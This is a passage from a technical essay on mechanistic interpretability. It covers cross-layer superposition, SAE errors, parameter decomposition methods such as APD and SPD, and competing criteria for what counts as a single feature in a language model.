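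The study failed to explain how the five MLPs divide the work. The researchers considered a scheme in which the first few layers scramble each name into a code almost perpendicular to every other name's code, and later layers look up the sport from the code. If the layers did only this, the sport would be unreadable from the stream until the lookup started. But a probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. A weaker version, in which the early layers scramble the names but also contribute some knowledge about sports, was almost impossible to confirm or refute. The team essentially gave up after six or seven person-months. They suspect there may be little to find, because knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict George Brett's sport, and a memorised list needs no meaningful intermediate steps.

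Even so, this is the best evidence from a language model that a single MLP doesn't compute a feature by itself. The feature is real, later computation uses it, and the researchers could not assign the lookup to one layer. But the layers depend on each other, which fits a sequence of unknown steps better than the parallel activity that Lindsey and colleagues had in mind. The study also isn't evidence that the model shares neurons because it has too few. The five MLPs have about 10,000 neurons each, which together is more than 30 for every athlete in the experiment. The model stores many other facts, but the researchers didn't measure how many of them use the same neurons.

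### Are SAE errors half-formed features?

If several layers build a feature gradually, the SAEs for the earlier layers might fail to represent the unfinished version, leaving it in their reconstruction errors. (Cross-layer transcoders have similar error terms in their attribution graphs.) A preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 2B looked for unfinished features in the SAE errors.

The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls", not "assistants". Earlier work had mapped a circuit of SAE latents and errors for this task. On the last token, "hate", the errors of successive layers mostly influence each other up to layer 17. The layer-17 error then strongly affects a latent for "plural subject" at layer 18, and after that the errors hardly matter until the last two layers.

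The researchers scored each intervention on a scale where 1 means the model prefers the correct verb as strongly as usual, and 0 means it does no better than if every part of the circuit had its average value. They kept only the prompts on which the model was confident, about a third of them, because the score is erratic on the rest. Replacing the last token's errors with their averages in all but the last two layers lowered the score to 0.13.

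Restoring the "plural subject" latent alone at layer 18 did nothing, though it should have repaired the damage if the errors were only an unfinished form of that feature. Restoring the 25 most important latents at layer 18 raised the score to about 0.6, and adding those at layer 19 raised it to roughly 0.8. With latents from layers 16 to 21, the top three were enough for a full recovery. The researchers concluded that several features at layers 18 and 19 might be in cross-layer superposition, with the earlier errors containing their unfinished forms.

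Almost any account of the errors predicts such a recovery. Suppose the errors contain an ordinary feature, complete at layer 14, that the SAEs never learned. If the model uses it to compute the latents at layer 18, removing it will damage those latents, and restoring them will repair the damage. The experiment shows where the missing information goes, but not whether it was half of a feature or the whole of a different one.

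The researchers doubt that the SAEs simply missed a feature, because a dozen in a row would have had to miss the same one, in a task as common as verb agreement. But Gemma Scope's SAEs share a random seed and a training method, so they might well miss the same things. The errors may also hold older, cruder mechanisms that training never removed, though the size of the damage counts against this, since a leftover mechanism shouldn't matter so much.

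Timing is also a problem for the idea that the errors are half-formed features. According to the circuit, attention doesn't bring the key information about the subject to the last token until layer 16. Yet the errors that matter most lie in layers 11 to 18, and removing just those lowers the score to about 0.3. The errors in layers 11 to 15 are unlikely to be a partly built "plural subject", because the key information about the subject hasn't arrived yet. They might carry something else that the task needs, such as the fact that a verb comes next. Gemma does have other latents that track whether a noun phrase is plural at every position, so some information about number could arrive earlier, but the timing still favours missing intermediate features.

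The team tried to train a crosscoder on these layers to see whether one latent would account for both the early errors and the later features, but gave up because too many of its latents never became active. Even a working crosscoder might not have settled the question, because crosscoders can merge separate features that always occur together.

### Splitting up the weights

Activations only show the results of a computation. The computation itself is in the weights, so another approach is to split the weights into parts and see whether the part responsible for a feature extends over several layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). The paper gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may belong to many neurons in many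 layers, but it should be possible to remove them all without affecting the network on inputs that don't involve the fact.

APD treats all the network's weights as one long vector θ and looks for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each component has one entry for every weight in the network, so it can include weights from any layer. Each training step first uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for the output on a given input. It then runs the network again with only the k most important components and adjusts them so that the output stays the same. A penalty also keeps each component simple, meaning low in rank. A rank-one matrix responds to only one direction in its input and produces output along only one direction, and a higher-rank matrix is a sum of several such matrices.

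To test the method, Braun and colleagues trained a small network on 100 inputs between −1 and 1, with only a few active at a time. For each input x, the network had to output x + ReLU(x). The residual stream carries x, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLUs, but there are 50 neurons. They call this "compressed computation". In one version, all 50 neurons are in a single MLP, and in another, two successive MLPs have 25 each.

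The two-layer version tests Olah's argument about spare depth on a network that was trained rather than wired by hand. One layer is enough to compute a ReLU, so the network could have assigned half of the functions to each layer. Instead, the neurons that contribute most to a given function lie in both layers. APD found components that match these functions and also span both layers. The match was less clean than in the one-layer version because more of the components covered two functions.

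The penalty on rank makes this result more convincing. If a component has a single rank-one matrix in one layer, splitting it over two layers gives it two such matrices and a higher penalty. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore slightly favours components in a single layer, but it still found components in two layers.

A neuron's contribution to a function was measured by multiplying how strongly it reads the input by how strongly it writes to the corresponding output. This leaves out anything the second MLP reads from the first. So the measurements show that both layers contribute, but not whether they work in parallel or whether the second partly uses the first's output.

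APD is impractical for larger networks because every component is as big as the network itself, and its results depend heavily on the choice of k. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems with a method called SPD, which splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces. For each piece and each input, a small network predicts how much the piece matters, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. At g = 0.95 the piece may lose up to 5 per cent of its strength, and at g = 0 it may lose any amount. Training also pushes every g towards zero, so g should stay high only where the output depends on the piece.

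SPD worked on both the two-layer network and a three-layer one with 17 neurons per layer and 102 functions, though the results varied with the random seed. In both networks, each function had its own piece in the input weights of every MLP. The pieces of the output weights, however, were all active together on every input, as if they formed one large component that spans all the layers and carries every neuron's output back to the residual stream.

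APD had instead divided the output weights of the single-layer network into about 100 parts, one for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues think this was a mistake caused by a poor choice of k. They are probably right, since SPD reproduces the network's computation more closely. Still, the two methods decomposed half of the MLP differently, in a network whose correct decomposition was supposed to be known. In SPD's decomposition, each function has its own part of the input weights, but all the functions share the output weights.

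### Does the toy model compute in superposition?

A more basic doubt is whether this network's 50 neurons really compute 100 ReLUs. Braun and colleagues chose the term "compressed computation" because they weren't sure the network was computing in superposition. Computation in superposition depends on sparse inputs, as in the constructed AND network. They suspected their network's solution depended less on sparsity than it would if it used superposition, but their experiments were inconclusive.

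Jai Bhagat and colleagues, including Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's main developers, went further in a 2025 post, *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*. Bushnaq and colleagues refer readers to this post, but they also report that SPD's results seem to fit an unpublished theory of computation in superposition better than APD's did.

The network's embeddings give it one way to do well without computing more ReLUs than it has neurons. Each of the 100 inputs has a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and the network reads each output along the matching input's direction. The cosine between two such directions is typically about 0.03 instead of 0, so an active input leaks slightly into the other 99 outputs even if the MLP does nothing.

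The leaks are small but numerous. For one active input, their squares add up to 99/1000 of the input's own square, which averages about 0.033 over values between −1 and 1. In a simple solution where each neuron computes one ReLU and the other 50 ReLUs are missing, the missing ReLUs add an average squared error of about 0.083. The leaks therefore add 40 per cent as much error as the missing ReLUs, and a network can improve its score considerably by using its neurons to cancel them. Beating the simple solution is evidence of superposition only if that solution also cancels as many leaks as it can.

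Perpendicular embeddings would remove this confusion, and 100 of them fit easily into 1,000 dimensions. If the trained network still did better than one that gives each neuron a single function, it would have to be computing more than 50 ReLUs to some useful degree. If its advantage disappeared, the neurons that seemed to share 100 functions would mostly have been correcting for overlap between the embeddings.

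In the second case, APD and SPD would still have shown that they can find weights in several layers that act on the same input, but the toy model would no longer be an example of cross-layer superposition. Cancelling leaks mostly means adding small corrections, which any number of layers can do together without computing a new feature. The evidence that training spreads a feature's computation over two layers would then be much weaker, since the neurons in both layers might be contributing corrections instead of parts of a ReLU.

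### From toy models to a language model

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire extended the approach to a small language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also looks for simple pieces of the weights, only a small fraction of which the model needs on any one input. The decomposition includes the model's attention layers, which have been hard to explain with SAEs and transcoders.

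The word "adversarial" refers to how the method tests whether pieces are unnecessary. SPD weakens them by random amounts, and the effects of random changes tend to cancel out. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unnecessary pieces can each shift the output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Weakening them all at random typically shifts the output by about 0.09. An adversary that looks for the most harmful combination can shift it by 5 by removing only the 500 pieces that push it up. A decomposition can therefore pass the random test while leaving out much of what the model does. The developers of VPD found that adversarial ablation seemed important for keeping their descriptions of the model accurate.

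Even a decomposition that passes this test would not show that several layers compute a feature together. Each piece lies in a single matrix, so researchers would still have to decide which pieces in different layers belong to the same mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues could use the 100 known functions to group the pieces in the toy models, but nobody knows a language model's functions in advance.

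In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ways of forming the groups. Grouping pieces that are active on the same inputs recovered the toy networks' mechanisms better than grouping them by how they affect the output's gradients, which he had expected to work best. He kept the coactivation method for the 67-million-parameter model.

Grouping by activity works well when a task has only one step, as in the toy networks. When a task takes several steps, such as going from Copenhagen to Denmark to the krone, this method can wrongly group successive steps into one mechanism that spans several layers, much as a cross-layer transcoder can.

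Weights do make the mistake easier to detect. Once researchers have a group of pieces, they can calculate how strongly the earlier piece's output feeds into the piece in the later layer, and they can cut only that connection, leaving both pieces in place. If the later piece then stops activating, the group shouldn't count as a joint computation until further tests have ruled out amplification and successive steps.

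## What should count as one feature?

To group pieces of the weights into mechanisms, Mayner had to choose a rule for which pieces belong together. Every method described so far relies on some rule of this kind, and different rules give different numbers of features even in a model that we understand completely. Researchers use at least five criteria:

- A direction at one layer. Anyone who trains a separate SAE on each layer treats French at layer 1 and French at layer 2 as two features.
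- The same direction at every layer. Yun and colleagues used this criterion when they learned a single dictionary for all of BERT's layers.
- The same firing pattern, whatever the direction. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as the conceptual difference between their crosscoders and Yun and colleagues' dictionary.
- The same causal role. Two directions belong to one feature if changing either has the same effect on what the model does later.
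- A component of the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and their colleagues look for the part of a network's weights that carries out one job.

In the three-layer toy model, these criteria give the following numbers of features:

| Criterion | Persistence | Drift | Joint computation | Direction reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction at one layer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Same direction at every layer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
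| Same firing pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Same causal role | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Component of the weights | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The last row counts the separate jobs the MLPs do. In the drift example, one piece of the weights detects French and two others rotate its direction. Under direction reuse, three pieces detect French, code and dates, and two more clear the direction between uses. If we group the pieces that are active on the same texts, as Mayner did, the last row becomes 1, 1, 1 and 3. This matches the firing row, so this grouping reintroduces the firing criterion.

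In this table, only the weights distinguish persistence from joint computation. Even the weights are inconclusive, because amplification would also give a count of 3 (one detector and two amplifiers).

The causal criterion can give a very different feature count from one based on activations. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison between an ordinary SAE and one trained to preserve the model's output and later activations. The ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction in the activations, while the other had two. Replacing the model's value along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the output, except at the first token.

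But it is hard to say where one causal role ends and another begins. Suppose the French vector stays the same across layers, and an attention head in layer 2 uses it to find the subject of a sentence, while the last layer uses it to choose French words. On a strict reading, the vector has two causal roles and counts as two features. The table's count of 1 is right only if both uses belong to a single role.

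### Matching pairs, mismatched ends

If A is the same feature as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Matching features by a cosine similarity threshold doesn't guarantee this. In the drift example, the directions at neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.7, the direction at layer 1 matches the one at layer 2, and the one at layer 2 matches the one at layer 3. But the directions at layers 1 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 0.28, so they don't match.

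The number of features then depends on which layer the others are compared with. Comparing them with layer 2 gives one feature, while comparing them with layer 1 gives two, one for layers 1 and 2 and another for layer 3. The table's count of 3 comes from treating directions as the same feature only if they are identical.

If two directions each have a cosine of t with a third, the cosine between them can be as low as 2t² − 1. For t = 0.7 this is −0.02, so two directions can both match a third and be nearly orthogonal to each other. To guarantee a cosine of at least 0.7 between the two, each would need a cosine of about 0.92 with the third.

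One remedy is to count everything in an unbroken chain of matches as one feature. This suits gradual drift, but it doesn't limit how far the direction can turn. If the French feature's direction kept turning by 37 degrees per layer, it would point almost exactly the opposite way after five more layers and still count as the same feature.

Chains can also join features that are unrelated to drift. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses chains to compare SAEs of different sizes at the same layer. It links latents whose decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in GPT-2 small, or 0.4 in Gemma 2 2B, and treats each connected group as a unit. It also gives an example in which a small SAE has three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine for combinations such as "blue square".

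If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally strong, "blue square" has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.707, with both "blue" and "square", which is just over the threshold. The combinations therefore link every colour to every shape, and all fifteen latents fall into one group.

### Features that fire together

Firing patterns avoid this problem if "the same" means exactly the same, but they can't separate features that always occur together. Suppose every legal text in a dataset is in French and every French text is legal. One latent can then represent both properties. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out that nobody can disentangle two such features on that distribution of texts. Their main theorem about recovering features therefore assumes that each feature sometimes appears without each of the others. An English contract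 would be enough to tell these two apart. An intervention could also separate them, if changing one direction affected the output's language and changing the other affected its legal content.

Comparing firing patterns can also make a feature and a more accurate version of it count as two different features. Suppose an early layer detects French from individual words and fires on 100 texts, ten of which are English texts with French place names. A later layer uses context and fires only on the other 90. If French is rare and every firing is equally strong, the correlation between the two layers is about 0.949. This falls just short of the 0.95 that Balcells and colleagues required before they counted a latent as passed on, so by their standard the feature has disappeared.

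A crosscoder latent has only one activation per token, so the crosscoder would need another latent or make an error on the ten texts. If the model uses both versions to choose French words, the causal criterion might give a more sensible answer, because the later layer would then have corrected the feature instead of replacing it.

### Does a linear representation survive drift?

In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah tried to clarify what it means for a model to represent features linearly. He thought the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and their intensity is represented by scaling. He considers the second claim much deeper.

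Drift can preserve both properties. If French has intensity a, layer 1 writes a × (1, 0). Layer 2 can turn this into a × (0.8, 0.6) by adding a × (−0.2, 0.6). Layer 2's contribution grows in proportion to a, so a stronger feature is still a longer vector.

But an MLP neuron with a threshold may not respond in proportion to the feature's intensity. Suppose layer 2 writes 2 × ReLU(a − 0.5) × (−0.2, 0.6). At an intensity of 0.5, layer 2 writes nothing and French stays at (0.5, 0). At 1, the result is (0.8, 0.6) as before, and at 2 it is (1.4, 1.8). The direction is therefore at 0, 37 or 52 degrees depending on the feature's intensity, so changing the intensity only scales the vector after layer 1 but also rotates it after layer 2. Researchers could look for this by estimating a concept's direction separately from weak and strong examples at each layer.

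Olah's two properties apply to one space of activations, so they can't tell us whether directions in different layers belong to the same feature. We can extend them by joining the three layers' activations into one long vector. Drifting French then becomes

a × (1, 0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.28, 0.96),

which is a single direction in six dimensions and scales with intensity. A crosscoder's decoder vectors for one latent, placed end to end, form a direction of this kind.

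This works only if the feature appears at the same depth every time. If the French feature doesn't form until layer 2 in some texts, the joined vector starts with two zeros, and its cosine with the original is only 0.82. The two vectors point in different directions, although both represent that the text is in French. Variation in depth is therefore a more serious problem than steady drift for a linear account of features across layers.

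Olah's account also allows features with more than one dimension, such as a circle of directions for the days of the week. Each point on the circle defines a ray, along which the day it represents grows more intense. He notes that no ray is privileged, so counting each ray as a feature would give infinitely many features. He would be more inclined to treat the circle as one feature if the model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

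Drift can look like such a feature. If we pool the toy model's three layers, the points for French form an arc, but they all mean the same thing and differ only in layer. Anyone who finds a curve in activations pooled from several layers should check for this before interpreting positions along it. Olah wasn't confident that any of these definitions would last, and thought definitions should change as research progresses.

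### A literal model or a simpler equivalent

The firing criterion allows a much simpler description of the model to replace a literal one. In the example by Lindsey and colleagues, the literal description has thirteen latents and the simplified one has three. The two descriptions would be isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure under different labels, if every intervention on one had a counterpart on the other with the same result.

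Some ways of redrawing a transformer meet this standard. For example, merging the six layers of the AND network into one wide layer loses only the order in which the layers run.

Merging thirteen latents into three loses some information. In the version where the MLPs in layers 3 and 4 combine Denmark and capital cities into Copenhagen, suppose each MLP writes half of Copenhagen. If we delete Denmark from the stream after layer 3, layer 4 can't write its half, and Copenhagen stays at half strength. The simplified description can't represent this intervention, because in it Denmark is either present throughout the model or absent throughout, so Copenhagen is either at full strength or missing.

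The simplified description therefore shows which features the model computes from which others, but not at which layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that such descriptions helped simplify graphs of how features interact, but they left open how to validate the descriptions.

### Is there one correct set of units?

The choice of criterion would matter less if a model had one correct list of features and researchers had a method that found it. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They argue that SAEs don't find such a set.

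One test of completeness is to add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer. If the reconstruction improves, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE now represents the same information twice. In one comparison, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in an SAE half the size had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29.

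One way to test whether an SAE's latents are atomic is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to rebuild each latent's decoder vector from a few simpler parts. In one experiment, a meta-SAE used 2,304 parts to rebuild 49,152 latents, with about four active for each. A latent for Albert Einstein was split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini identified the latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

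These parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder vectors, so much of what makes up "Einstein" may not be a combination of simpler features. The sparsity penalty could also have introduced some of the parts through absorption, a process Shi and colleagues review. In absorption, a general latent stops firing whenever a more specific one fires, and the specific latent's decoder vector includes the general direction instead. If a latent for scientists did not fire on Einstein, "Einstein" would have to include the scientist direction, even if the model represented the two separately. Shi and colleagues also note that the meta-SAE test used only decoder weights, not activations or interventions on the model.

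Peng and colleagues defend the idea of atomic features. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions out of M, that the amount of each direction can be recovered from the sum, and that every combination of K features occurs with enough variation in strength. From these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary with the same M and K can reproduce the activations exactly. No dictionary can reproduce them with fewer than K active features per input, and one with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active features on some inputs.

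This is compatible with the "blue square" example, where nine combined latents replace six simple ones and halve the number that are active, because the two make different assumptions about how features vary. If blue and square are always either absent or at full strength, a single combined direction can reconstruct any blue square. But if a shape is intensely blue and only roughly square, the combined direction has the wrong proportions, and the simple latents are needed. Whether features vary independently in strength is therefore a crux of the dispute, and researchers could measure it.

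Peng and colleagues also show that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should still recover the most common ones, if it allows a suitable number of active latents. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26 to 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance.

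They found that latents in small SAEs can be composites too. One of the 4,096 latents in a small SAE fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which the largest SAE represented with separate latents. Leask and colleagues, by contrast, decomposed latents from a large SAE into ones like those of a smaller SAE. Each team treats the other's composites as the simpler units, so we can't tell which dictionary is atomic just by decomposing one into the other.

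The overlap between SAEs is evidence against the view that dictionaries are arbitrary, but nearly a third of the directions had no consistent match. The models also produce embeddings of whole texts, whereas Leask and colleagues studied token-by-token activations. Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs find canonical units, but they say they are uncertain whether such units exist.

Other replies change the question. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs can learn highly consistent features across training runs if researchers choose the architecture and training carefully. This would make results easier to reproduce, but several runs could make the same mistake. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) objects that researchers demand uniqueness or atomicity without saying what the features are for. It takes the purpose to be explaining a model's decisions to people, and derives five requirements: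 no duplicate units, no missing concepts, one concept per unit, no unused units, and few active units on any input.

By these requirements, having thirteen latents for three features is a flaw in an explanation of the whole model, because ten are duplicates. It isn't a flaw in an explanation of a single layer, because each layer has only one latent per feature. The right units therefore depend on the explanation. Zhang and Wang add that meeting all five requirements doesn't guarantee that the model uses the units causally.

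Even if every layer had a canonical set of features, we would still have to decide whether features in different layers count as one. Peng and colleagues' theorem, applied to each layer separately, could give each its own unique dictionary, but it wouldn't connect them. If we apply the theorem to the joined activations of three layers, a feature that persists or drifts steadily is a single direction. Splitting every such feature by layer would triple both M and K, so using single directions would be more efficient. But the theorem doesn't determine whether we should join the layers.

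### What evidence supports each criterion?

Shi and colleagues distinguish six kinds of claim about a feature. Their definitions suggest which criterion each kind of evidence can support:

| Claim | What a researcher has to show | Criterion it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the property better than a method that ignores the activations | None by itself |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type reads the property to a stated accuracy | Same firing pattern |
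| Identification | A method recovers the direction itself, up to its order in the list, sign and scale | Same direction |
| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same with reconstructed activations | None for a single feature |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Same causal role |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the effects of interventions it wasn't fitted to | Component of the weights, or an isomorphic model |

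Meeting one of these criteria doesn't imply meeting all the earlier ones. For example, a decoder may detect French accurately from a layer's activations even though no method can identify the model's own direction for it. If decoders at layers 1 and 3 both succeed, the information is available at both layers, but the model may represent it with different features.

Identification doesn't determine a feature's scale, which matters especially for features across layers. In the toy model, persistence and joint computation have the same direction at every layer and differ only in length, so even a perfect list of directions for every layer couldn't distinguish them. Functional substitution has a different weakness, which is that it tests a whole dictionary at once. A dictionary that merges French with legal content could pass as long as the two always occur together.

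### Counting, steering and monitoring

Separate SAEs with 16,384 latents at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers have about 426,000 latents in total. If every latent represented a feature that lasted five layers, as many of Balagansky and colleagues' matches seemed to, merging the copies would leave about 85,000 features. Parameter decomposition instead counts pieces of a model's weights. Shi and colleagues report that VPD found about 6,500 to 7,000 active pieces in a 67-million-parameter model, almost regardless of how many it was allowed, but a piece is not necessarily a whole feature.

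Missing features may distort a feature count more than duplicates do. Olah observed in Anthropic's notes that a dictionary of 13 million features included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude's knowledge also covered individual coffee shops and street intersections. He estimated at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. By comparison, merging copies across 26 layers can reduce a count by a factor of at most 26.

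To steer a feature, a researcher needs its direction at the layer where they intervene. In the drift example, adding layer 1's direction (1, 0) after layer 3 strengthens French by only 0.28. To strengthen it by 1, the researcher would have to add about 3.6 times as much, which would also push the stream by 3.4 in a direction unrelated to French. Under joint computation, if the researcher removes French after layer 2, layer 3 can still write its share of 0.4.

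A latent that detects a concept well may still be a poor way to control it. Shi and colleagues describe work on image generators in which researchers tried to erase concepts by scaling down SAE latents, which damaged 43 to 61 per cent of the images. When the researchers used the latents only to find the parts of an image that contained the concept, and replaced those parts by other means, the share of damaged images in one system fell from 57 to 16 per cent. The latents had evidently located the concept, and the problem was scaling them down to remove it.

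Monitoring depends more on firing patterns. A monitor needs high specificity, meaning that the concept is usually present when the monitor fires, and high sensitivity, meaning that the monitor usually fires when the concept is present. Anthropic's team found sensitivity harder to measure, and saw some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic. A monitor that tracks only one of them would miss part of the topic.

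A good match in direction doesn't guarantee sensitivity either. Shi and colleagues cite tests with known features in which some latents pointed in the right direction but never fired when the feature was present. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for words beginning with S was fairly accurate overall but didn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter, so a search for similar directions would probably not have found it.
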